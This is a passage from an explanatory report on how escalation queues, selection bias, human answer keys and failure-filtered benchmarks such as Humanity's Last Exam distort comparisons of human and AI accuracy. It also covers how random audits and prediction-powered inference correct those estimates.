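The AI used the Compare Confidence rule, which passes on an image when the person seems more likely than the AI to be right, so these images were not selected for being hard for people. The groups also classified different images, so the higher scores come largely from easier ones. Hemmer and colleagues argue that people also performed better because they were more confident in their own ability. By the researchers' estimates, this confidence accounts for about 0.5 of the 3.4 extra images that the informed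 group got right, and people may have felt more capable simply because the images were easier.

The experiment does show that a queue need not discourage its reviewers. A rule that accounts for human strengths can send people work they do well and enjoy. A plain confidence threshold does not account for those strengths. It selects cases that are hard for the AI, and many of these are hard for people too.

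### Changes over time

Hemmer and colleagues' task took about ten minutes, which is too short to show a loss of skill. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) looked at somewhat longer periods in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*. They reanalysed six studies in which radiologists and other trained readers worked through lists of images. An unusually high share of the images were abnormal, as might be true of a list of escalated cases.

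In a session of 100 chest scans, half of them with nodules, the share of nodules that readers found fell by 41 percentage points from beginning to end. In sessions of 27 mammograms, readers found more cancers and correctly cleared more of the healthy women as they went on. Long sessions of concentrated work may therefore reduce detection, but the cause could be tiredness or a shift in readers' threshold for reporting a finding, and a break might reverse the drop.

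None of these studies followed reviewers through weeks or months in which they saw only escalated cases. A platform could test for lost skill by giving its reviewers comparable sets of routine and hard cases before the AI takes over the routine ones and at intervals afterwards. Measuring only their accuracy on the queue would not be enough, because it drops as soon as the easy cases are removed, even if their skill is unchanged.

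## Comparing people and AI on the escalated cases

Removing the easy cases lowers measured accuracy for both people and the AI, but usually more for the AI, because escalation rules are meant to select cases the AI handles poorly. Comparing the two only on escalated cases therefore tends to favour people. The table shows this for the invented platform.

| Messages | People right | AI right | Difference |
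|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated (1,000) | 75.0% | 60.0% | People ahead by 15 points |
| Routine (9,000) | 97.0% | 98.0% | AI ahead by 1 point |
| All (10,000) | 94.8% | 94.2% | People ahead by 0.6 points |

The platform's managers see only the first row, which is accurate for the queue but misleading as a general comparison. It overstates people's advantage 25-fold and leaves out the AI's lead on nine-tenths of the messages. Managers who relied on it for all messages might give the routine ones back to people, which would add 90 errors.

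Results on the queue can't show whether the AI or people are more accurate overall. If people made 340 errors on the routine messages instead of 270, the AI would be slightly more accurate on the full 10,000, but the results on the queue would be the same. A test set made only of the AI's known failures would favour people even more than the queue does.

Cases that people find unusually hard have the opposite effect. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" discuss each case. Park (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from a medical journal, while physicians with textbooks and internet search were right on 36%. On emergency-room cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The AI's lead fell from 47 points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better.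 Park also reports the objection that the physicians were internists and generalists, whereas hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or teams.

### When human labels are the answer key

The 75% and 60% assume that someone knows the right answers. In practice, the platform may have only its reviewers' labels and treat those as correct. On a yes-or-no question, the AI then gets credit when both it and the reviewer are right, and also when both are wrong. If their errors are independent:

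measured accuracy = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

Here a is the AI's true accuracy and h is the reviewers'. For the escalated messages, a = 0.60 and h = 0.75, so the AI's measured accuracy is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55. The reviewers score 100% by definition, because their own labels are used as the correct answers.

The distortion grows as the AI improves. An AI that was right on 80% of the escalated messages would score 65%, and one that was never wrong would score 75%, because any improvement in accuracy would raise the score by only half as much.

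If people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, the AI's measured accuracy is higher. On the platform, it could range from 35%, if they were never wrong about the same message, to 85%, if the AI was wrong on every message that people got wrong. Jain and colleagues report that individual raters in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment were right on 71.3% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. With one such rater's labels as the answer key, the AI's measured accuracy would be about 58%, compared with its true accuracy of 60.5%. If the rater's errors were independent of the AI's, it would be about 54%.

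The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends calling such figures "agreement" instead of accuracy. Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. In one of the guidance's examples, a new test is positive for 90.9% of the people who test positive on an older one. When the condition becomes about a third as common, this share falls to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. A platform could see a similar drop when the mix of messages in its queue changes.

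### The DeepMind comparison

In Jain and colleagues' study, three raters trained in fact-checking judged each of the 1,918 sentences, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The study compared the AI with a separate group of 475 less specialised raters recruited online, with an average of 5.5 judging each sentence. A single one of these raters was right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

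Because people rated every sentence, we can also calculate how they did on the 1,638 that the AI would have kept. Their majority vote was right on about 1,546 sentences in all, including 200 of the low-confidence ones, so it was right on about 1,346 of the 1,638.

| Sentences | AI | People, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Other 1,638 | About 92% | About 82% |

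People were 11 points more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences but 7 points less accurate overall, so comparing them only on the escalated cases would have wrongly suggested that people were more accurate overall. An appendix to the paper gives the majority vote's overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. The higher figure would raise people's accuracy on the sentences outside the low-confidence group to about 87%, still below the AI's.

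Routing by confidence raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which amounts to only about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI reached alone. The gain was statistically significant, but it could be smaller on new sentences, because Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

### Helping people with the low-confidence sentences

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, which could include its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence.

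The table shows the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

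Showing raters search results with selected evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, but much worse than people with no help when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. Showing the verdict with a confidence score, but no evidence or reasoning, also led to over-reliance.

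Raters over-relied on the AI even though the display warned them that its verdict could be wrong. In a further experiment, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the verdicts still followed the AI when it was wrong.

One group saw two AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but at 64.9% they were no more accurate than people working alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that some raters may have ignored the outputs because there was so much text.

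The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table held for other sentences, showing the verdicts would work better than showing only the evidence whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. It was right on only 60.5% of the low-confidence sentences, but on about 92% of the others. Jain and colleagues did find that some other forms of help worked better than evidence alone when the AI was more confident. A developer who tested assistance on all cases could therefore choose a kind that makes reviewers less accurate on the escalated ones.

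The ten groups had too few ratings per sentence for majority voting to help much. Jain and colleagues therefore collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and evidence. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Combining those verdicts with the AI's confident ones gave 91.3% accuracy overall.

### How practice changed the benefit

A third wave of experiments used the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Without help, individual raters were 82.7% accurate on all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Practice is the likely reason, although weaker raters may also have been less likely to return. The next table shows the whole system's accuracy with each set of majority votes on the low-confidence sentences.

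| Who judged the 280 low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI itself | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Extra ratings after the second wave, evidence shown | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence shown | 90.5% |
| Third wave, evidence, reasoning and verdicts shown | 89.3% |
| Third wave, the same with confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence made almost no difference for these more practised raters, but showing them the AI's full output with its confidence lowered their individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

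The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may not be due to the evidence alone, because many of the people who gave the extra ratings could have taken part before, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. The comparison between the ten groups, which worked at the same time, better supports the claim that search results and quotations help less practised raters. But every form of help slowed raters down, so a platform might do better to use that time for training or extra votes.

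### Verification bias

Verification bias, which skewed the models that read ECGs, also distorts estimates of a test's accuracy. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA is above a certain level, so they learn little about how many cancers the test misses.

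An escalation rule can be analysed as a test for AI errors. The test is positive when the rule escalates a message, and human review then shows whether the AI was wrong. Sensitivity is the share of the AI's errors that the rule escalates, and specificity is the share of the AI's correct decisions that the rule does not escalate. The table applies this analysis to the invented platform, assuming for simplicity that the review is always right.

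| Messages reviewed | AI errors found in the queue | AI errors found among routine messages | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 400 | 180 | 69% | 94% |
| All escalated, 1 in 20 routine | 400 | 9 | 98% | 42% |
| Escalated only | 400 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The rule catches 69% of the AI's errors. If people review only the queue, it appears to catch all of them, because the errors it missed aren't counted. Its specificity also appears far lower than it is, because the calculation leaves out most of the AI's correct decisions.

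One figure, the AI's 40% error rate on the escalated messages, is correct in every row. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result.

Begg and Greenes' correction uses the checked cases to estimate the rest. In the second row, reviewers find errors in 9 of about 450 routine messages, or 2%. Applying that rate to all 9,000 gives 180 errors and the true sensitivity of 69%. Importance weighting uses the same reasoning, and both fail if nobody checks any routine messages. The correction also becomes unreliable when the sample contains very few of the errors that the test missed.

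The bias is common in published medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies. It can also be large enough to matter to doctors. *Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology* (2013) describes an analysis of 21 studies of exercise tests for heart disease, with 49,006 patients in total. Adjusting for which patients doctors sent for the definitive test significantly lowered sensitivity and raised specificity.

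A weaker check on the remaining cases does not fully solve the problem. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether a simple movement test could rule out a broken elbow. Patients with a positive result were supposed to get an X-ray, and those with a negative result a follow-up phone call, but 181 patients with negative results also had an X-ray. Using these X-rays to correct the figures lowered the estimated share of negative results that were right to below the 97% the test needed. A platform makes a similar mistake if it has people review the escalated messages but counts a routine decision as correct whenever no user complains.

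### Checking only the disagreements

When people and an AI have both judged the same cases, a platform may save money by asking an expert to settle only their disagreements. This leaves out the cases where both made the same mistake. If errors on the 1,000 escalated messages are independent, the answers divide as follows:

| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 450 | 150 |
| AI wrong | 300 | 100 |

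The expert sees the 450 messages on which people and the AI disagree. If the platform assumes the other 550 answers are correct, it counts the 100 shared mistakes as successes. The AI then appears right 70% of the time instead of 60%, and people 85% instead of 75%. The gap between them is still 15 points, so the procedure can show which is better on these messages, but not how often either one is right.

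The more mistakes people and the AI share, the better both look. If the AI had also been wrong on all 250 messages that people got wrong, people would appear perfect and the AI would score 85%. The effect can be large with real answers too. People and the AI were both wrong on 22% of the safety-related items that Shi and colleagues studied, so checking only the disagreements would have raised people's score from 62.5% to 84.5% and the AI's from 65.3% to 87.3%.

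The FDA warns companies against this practice, known as discrepant resolution, and gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, but both are wrong about 7 of those. A definitive test finds the new test right on 8 of the 9 disagreements, and the company corrects the older test's results to match the definitive test. The new test then appears to be right on 219 patients (99.5%), when it was right on only 212 (96.4%). The correction can only turn disagreements into agreements, so even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the new test's apparent score.

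Companies and researchers still handle these cases differently. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results rose to 95.3% after further testing of the discrepant ones. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* also describes retesting only the discrepancies. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 cases, but the researchers did not use it to reclassify any results, partly because they had run it only on the discrepancies.

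A better procedure, which *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits to Meier (1998), also checks a random sample of the agreements. On the platform, an expert who checked 55 of the 550 agreed messages could expect to find about 10 shared mistakes. Multiplying by 10 would give an estimate of 100 shared mistakes among all 550.

### A human baseline that falls while people stay the same

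A platform that measures its reviewers on each year's queue may conclude that they are getting worse. Suppose 10,000 messages with the same mix of difficulty arrive each year, and reviewers would make 520 errors a year if they judged all of them. Each year the AI improves and takes over the easier part of the previous year's queue.

| Year | Messages in the queue | Reviewers' errors on them | Accuracy on the queue | Accuracy if they judged all 10,000 |
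|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 10,000 | 520 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 | 75% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 500 | 175 | 65% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 200 | 90 | 55% | 94.8% |

The baseline falls by 20 points between years 1 and 3, although no reviewer has changed. A fall like this happens whenever the cases that remain hard for the AI are also harder than average for people. The DeepMind data show the first step with real ratings: the majority vote's accuracy dropped by 9 points only because fewer sentences counted.

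A falling baseline can make an AI seem to catch up with people. If the AI were right on 60% of each year's queue, it would trail the reviewers by 15 points in year 1 and lead them by 5 in year 3. The lead would be real for those 200 messages, but people would not have become worse at the work as a whole. A developer could also make the opposite mistake by keeping the 75% from year 1 as the standard for human performance and rejecting an AI that scored 60% on the year 3 queue, even though it beat the reviewers there.

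Cardiologists argued over a similar trend when the specificity of a heart scan performed during exercise seemed to decline over the years. Horton, Gordon and colleagues pointed out in *Specificity of Exercise Radionuclide Ventriculography* that doctors who see a normal scan should be less likely to order the invasive test that would confirm it. The calculation would then leave out healthy patients whom the scan had correctly cleared, so the data could not establish that the scan had become less specific.

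The baseline, people's accuracy on the queue, does not have to fall. It can stay high if the escalation rule sends people the cases they are good at, and practice can raise it, as it probably did for the DeepMind raters. Accuracy could therefore stay flat even while reviewers improve, if their cases are also getting harder.

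## Data sets built from cases that models got wrong

Developers select cases in a similar way when they build test sets. They let a model answer a large pool of questions and keep only the ones it gets wrong, since a question that every model answers correctly can't show which model is better. This filter selects questions on which the model's answer differs from the answer key, so it catches confident errors, which escalation based on a confidence threshold would miss, as well as questions whose answer key is wrong.

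### Why wrong answer keys get through the filter

Suppose a pool has 10,000 questions and 2% of the answer keys are wrong. A model correctly answers 90% of the 9,800 questions with correct keys, and its answers never match a wrong key. A filter that keeps only the questions where the model's answer differs from the key will keep the 980 questions that the model missed and all 200 questions with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 2% in the pool to about 17% in the filtered set.

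If e is the share of wrong keys in the pool and a is the model's accuracy on sound questions, then:

share of wrong keys after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

A better model makes the problem worse, because it removes more of the sound questions and none of the faulty ones.

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
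| 50% | 4,900 | 200 | 4% |
| 90% | 980 | 200 | 17% |
| 95% | 490 | 200 | 29% |
| 99% | 98 | 200 | 67% |

Requiring several models to fail has the same effect. If a second model also misses half of the 980 sound questions, requiring both to fail keeps 490 of them and all 200 questions with wrong keys, so wrong keys again affect 29% of the set. In practice, a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, and the filter then discards the question. If that happened with a quarter of the wrong keys, the 17% would fall to 13%.

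Wrong answers in the key also limit the scores. On the set of 1,180 questions, a later model that was always right would score only 83%. A model that was right on 60% of the sound questions would score 50%, and one right on 80% would score 66%, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 17. A model could score above 83% only by giving some of the wrong answers in the key, perhaps because the test had leaked into its training data.

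### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of very difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from experts. A question with a short written answer qualified only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed this filter, and 2,500 of them are in the public set. Human reviewers assessed the questions, but they did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

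In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Human experts and FutureHouse's own AI tools compared the answers and their explanations with published research. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the questions (±3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

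One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. FutureHouse thought the organisers' rewards for questions that models failed had encouraged trick questions that confused even their writers.

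The organisers responded with their own expert review and revised their paper. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the answers to 15.4% of questions overall and to about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. When one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate. Much of the gap between the two reviews may therefore come from how many experts had to object before a question was flagged. The organisers also argue that experts disagree about as often on other tests at this level.

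That argument implies that the filter may not be the main cause. By the formula above, 18% wrong answer keys after filtering would require about 10% in the original pool if the models could answer half of the sound questions, or about 4% if they could answer four fifths. Experts writing very difficult questions could plausibly make that many mistakes. Separating the two causes would require applying the same review to submissions that the models had answered correctly.

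A later revision provides better evidence about the filter. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check all 2,500 questions and ran several leading models eight times on each. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 had correct answer keys and needed only their explanations corrected. The table shows models' scores on the questions without images, before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

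| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
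| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

For most models, the gain on all questions is about 26% of the gain on the corrected ones, which implies that about a quarter of the questions were reworded or given a new answer. For every model in the table, the corrected questions were easier than the set as a whole. This would be expected if many of them had passed the original filter because of defects rather than difficulty.

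The corrections changed the scores much more than the ranking. Apart from one broken tie, the seven models stayed in the same order, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 7 points to 5.

Zhai and colleagues' corrections are also open to dispute. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "always", which is correct in theory, but the original answer may describe real hardware better. The reviewers also saw the models' answers while checking the keys, which could have biased some decisions in the models' favour.

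Models also had lower confidence on questions with defective wording. Their average confidence on those questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points after the repairs. A review queue selected by a confidence threshold may therefore include badly posed cases, which a reviewer can't answer correctly without changing the question.

### Telling wrong keys from hard questions

Comparing the answers marked wrong is an easy way to find possible errors in the answer key. Different models will often give different wrong answers to a hard question. If several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong.

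Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. They ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions and investigated 69 with disputed answer keys. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), 63 of those keys were wrong, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

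The 63 questions with wrong keys make up only 1.2% of the full set but 91% of the disputed questions. As in the calculation, wrong keys are concentrated there because the models are so accurate that few sound questions remain. A developer who built a "hard" version of MMLU from those 69 questions would mostly be testing whether models repeat MMLU's mistakes. The share of wrong keys in the full set could be higher than 1.2%, since models may have agreed with some of them.

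*From Small to Large* (2026) describes 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. One refers to a figure that is missing from the data set, so nobody could answer it from the text. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help first, but the answer key lists checking the pulse. In a third, the text of the option marked correct is corrupted. The study recommends reviewing all 107 but does not count them as data set errors, because no independent clinician has judged them. This caution is sensible, since models that learned from similar texts can also share a misconception.

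### Effects on rankings and on training

A filtered set is biased against the model used to filter it, even if every answer in its key is correct. Suppose two models each answer 90% of a pool correctly, and each misses half of the questions the other misses. On the questions the first model missed, it scores 0% and the second scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on the full pool. Comparisons on an escalation queue similarly favour people over the AI that selected the cases.

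Phang and colleagues studied such data sets in 2021 by filtering existing language tests with 18 different models. Stronger filtering models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the models under test could change depending on which model did the filtering. The filter also kept an unusually large share of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Comparisons between models on the filtered questions therefore depended heavily on the labels most open to dispute, and did not reliably show which model was better on ordinary questions.

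Other researchers asked people to write new questions that would fool a model, then used the questions for training. In a large experiment from the same year, Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowd workers to write reading-comprehension questions either to fool a model or without a model involved. Compared with models trained on the ordinary questions, models trained on the questions written to fool a model usually did better on other questions of that kind but worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources.

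Wallace and colleagues got a more favourable result in 2022 by collecting examples for much longer. Over 20 rounds, people wrote examples to fool a model that decides whether a statement follows from a passage. The model improved between rounds, so they had to keep looking for new weaknesses. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on examples written without a model to fool. But the examples covered only a small set of passages, so the study is weaker evidence about ordinary data from elsewhere.

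The two results are compatible because a few rounds collect the weaknesses of one model at one time, while many rounds can cover much more of the task. But Wallace and colleagues' result doesn't show that an escalation queue would do as well over 20 rounds. People who set out to fool a model can look for its confident mistakes, which a queue leaves out.

### Humanity's First Exam

Easy questions can go through the same kind of filter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes a Google test of questions that most people can answer but models sometimes get wrong. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

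The team first collected failures that people had shared on social media and used them to choose question types. It then wrote new questions and ran five models four times on each. A question could serve as a seed if any model got it wrong at least once. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, with each family built around a seed question.

This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose each of the five models has a 95% chance of answering a sound question correctly on each try. If all 20 tries were independent, 64% of sound questions would produce at least one mistake and stay in the pool. If 2% of the original questions had wrong answer keys, about 3% of the filtered set would have them. That share would be about 8% if each model's four tries always succeeded or failed together. A rule requiring all five models to fail would leave almost only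 questions with wrong keys, unless the models tended to miss the same questions.

Kelly and colleagues also required each seed to pass a review: the task had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure had to look absurd. Reviewers can check questions like these more easily than a disputed point in biochemistry. The scores are a further check on the answer keys. The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. If a key were wrong, a model would be marked wrong every time it gave the true answer, so the answers of a best model that scores 98% can consistently differ from at most about 11 of the 544 keys.

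When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on repeated tries, the average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. A typical top model therefore made at least one error in about 19 of the 136 families. The models could solve nearly all of these tasks, but not every time.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 31% involved misjudging positions, directions or paths in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. These figures describe errors on this test, not in everyday use, because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include images and the team selected its seeds for surprising failures. Because of that selection, a company also can't use the 96–98% figure to predict how often a model will get the company's routine cases right. The figure is probably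 too low for simple questions in general, since questions that never caused an error could not become seeds.

Google is now asking the public, through a competition, to write more everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas reports that the competition runs until December 15, 2026, with $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise as prizes. Google keeps 432 of the existing questions private so that developers can't train on them.

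### Why hard sets remain useful

A filtered set can compare strong models with far fewer questions than an ordinary one. Suppose one model would make 100 errors on 10,000 sound questions and another would make 200. On a random sample of 1,000, they would make about 10 and 20 errors, and the difference could easily vary by 5 or so by chance. Now suppose the sample is instead 1,000 questions that an older model missed, and these include 80 of the first model's errors and 160 of the second's. The difference is now 80, and chance would typically change it by about 15, so the comparison is much clearer, provided the answer keys are right and the older model's weaknesses don't happen to favour one of the two.

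Current tests show the need for harder problems. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) began with 52 standard engineering problems. Of 13 models, 11 solved at least 45, and four solved all 52, so the test could not rank those four. The researchers then wrote 25 harder problems, on which the scores of 14 models ranged from 0 to 25.

Even on that set, the top models could not be ranked, because seven models solved between 22 and 25 of the 25 problems. With so few questions, a score of 23 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 75% and 98%. Hard sets also go out of date quickly. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists Humanity's Last Exam among its legacy tests and uses HLE-Diamond in its current index.

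The engineering problems avoid much of the trouble with filtered sets because they were made harder by design, not collected from a particular model's failures, and every answer was checked with two independent methods. A developer who starts from a model's failures can similarly have experts check the answer key for every question that survives the filter. In the example with 10,000 questions, the experts would check 1,180 keys and, if they made no mistakes, catch all 200 wrong ones.

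## Auditing routine cases and correcting the labels

Experts who check every answer in a set of hard cases can correct that set, but they learn nothing about the cases outside it. A random audit of routine cases provides that missing information, along with the known selection probabilities that LURE and similar estimates require. Shifts in the reviewers' judgment need other remedies.

### An audit of 300 routine messages

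Suppose the invented platform picks 300 of its 9,000 routine messages at random and has experts decide the right answer for each. The experts can expect to find 6 of the AI's 180 errors. Counting each of these errors 30 times, as in the earlier example of importance weighting, gives an estimate of 180 routine errors. Adding the 400 errors on escalated messages gives an overall error rate of 5.8%.

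The number of errors in the sample would typically vary by about 2.4. Multiplied by 30, that is about 72 errors, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. If the platform found exactly 6 errors, it could be 95% confident that the AI's error rate was between about 4.7% and 7.9%.

The calculation assumes that the experts are right. Ordinary reviewers are wrong on 3% of routine messages, more often than the AI. If human and AI errors were independent, one reviewer would disagree with the AI on about 15 of the 300 messages, and about 9 of those disagreements would be the reviewer's mistakes. If the platform treated that reviewer's labels as the truth, the AI would appear to make about 440 routine errors instead of 180. Having experts settle the 15 disagreements would remove most of this distortion and take little of their time, although they should also check some of the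 messages on which the reviewer and the AI agree.

Rare errors require much larger audits. The table is for a platform with far more than 10,000 messages. Its last column gives the audit size needed to estimate the routine error rate with a standard error of a quarter of that rate.

| Routine decisions that are wrong | Errors expected in 300 | Chance of finding none in 300 | Audit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
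| 2% | 6 | 0.2% | 780 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 22% | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% | 16,000 |

The same applies to rare kinds of error. The platform's 60 insults in new slang are 0.7% of its routine messages, so a sample of 300 would contain about 2 of them, with a 13% chance of containing none. Finding even one could alert the managers to a mistake that no escalated message had revealed. They could then search for similar messages and label those for training, but they should leave these messages out of the error estimate because their selection probability is unknown.

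### Where to look hardest

A stratified audit divides the routine cases into groups and samples each at its own rate. The usual rule, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes a group's sample proportional to:

number of cases in the group × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the group's error rate. Suppose the 2,000 routine messages nearest the confidence threshold contain 110 of the AI's errors and the other 7,000 contain 70. The rule assigns 119 of the 300 audits to the first group and 181 to the second. This lowers the standard error only from 0.72 to 0.65 points. A simple random audit would need about 360 messages to achieve the same standard error. The gain is small because many of the errors are in messages the AI is confident about. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, also finds modest savings. Sampling the groups at different rates reduced the number of human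 reviews by up to 12.9% when the AI predicted human ratings very well in one group and badly in another, and by barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

The rule needs error rates that nobody knows beforehand, so auditors usually start with a pilot. A pilot of 50 messages from the confident group has a 61% chance of containing no errors, in which case the rule would assign that group no further audits. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) avoids this with the "rule of three". If a sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, so the auditor uses that limit (6% for a sample of 50) instead of zero.

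Farahat's study shows what an audit can miss if it checks only the cases an AI has flagged. A 7-billion-parameter language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, and Farahat used the labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay. About 95% of the postings the model flagged as remote were remote according to their text, so the usual check would have approved the labels. But the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than similar jobs when Farahat used the model's labels, and about 15% more after an audit of both flagged and unflagged postings.

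To find the cause, Farahat treated the employers' own markings as the truth and corrected one kind of error at a time. Correcting the misses eliminated the bias, but correcting the false positives had no effect on it. The model tended to catch remote jobs when this was stated at the top of a short posting and to miss them when it was mentioned once in a long one. The long postings were for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared.

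Finding missed remote jobs took many readings. Most postings were unflagged and contained no keyword suggesting remote work. Farahat's readers checked 336 of these 28,500 postings and found no remote jobs, which puts an upper limit of about 0.9% on the share of remote jobs in the group. With a smaller first sample, the limit was 3.3%, and a share that high would have noticeably changed one of the pay estimates.

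This result comes from one data set, and misses don't always cause the most bias. Farahat shows that when errors are random and the class is rare, false positives usually cause more of it. To find out which situation applies, the platform has to audit some of the messages the AI called harmless as well as some it called violations.

Farahat also hid the salaries from the readers. In an earlier reading with salaries visible, one person's judgments of which jobs were remote had followed pay about three times as steeply, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. Similarly, the platform's auditors should not see the AI's verdict before giving their own.

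### Combining a small audit with many AI labels

An audit can also correct figures that the platform calculates from the AI's labels, such as the share of messages that break the rules. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple formula for this:

estimate = average AI label over all cases + average of (human label − AI label) over the audited cases

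Suppose the AI calls 900 of the 9,000 routine messages violations, and its 180 errors are 150 missed violations and 30 false alarms. The true number of violations is then 1,020, or 11.3%, but the AI's labels give 10%. An audit of 300 messages would find, on average, 5 missed violations and 1 false alarm, so correcting the labels raises the audit's violation rate by (5 − 1)/300, or 1.3 percentage points. Adding this to 10% gives 11.3%.

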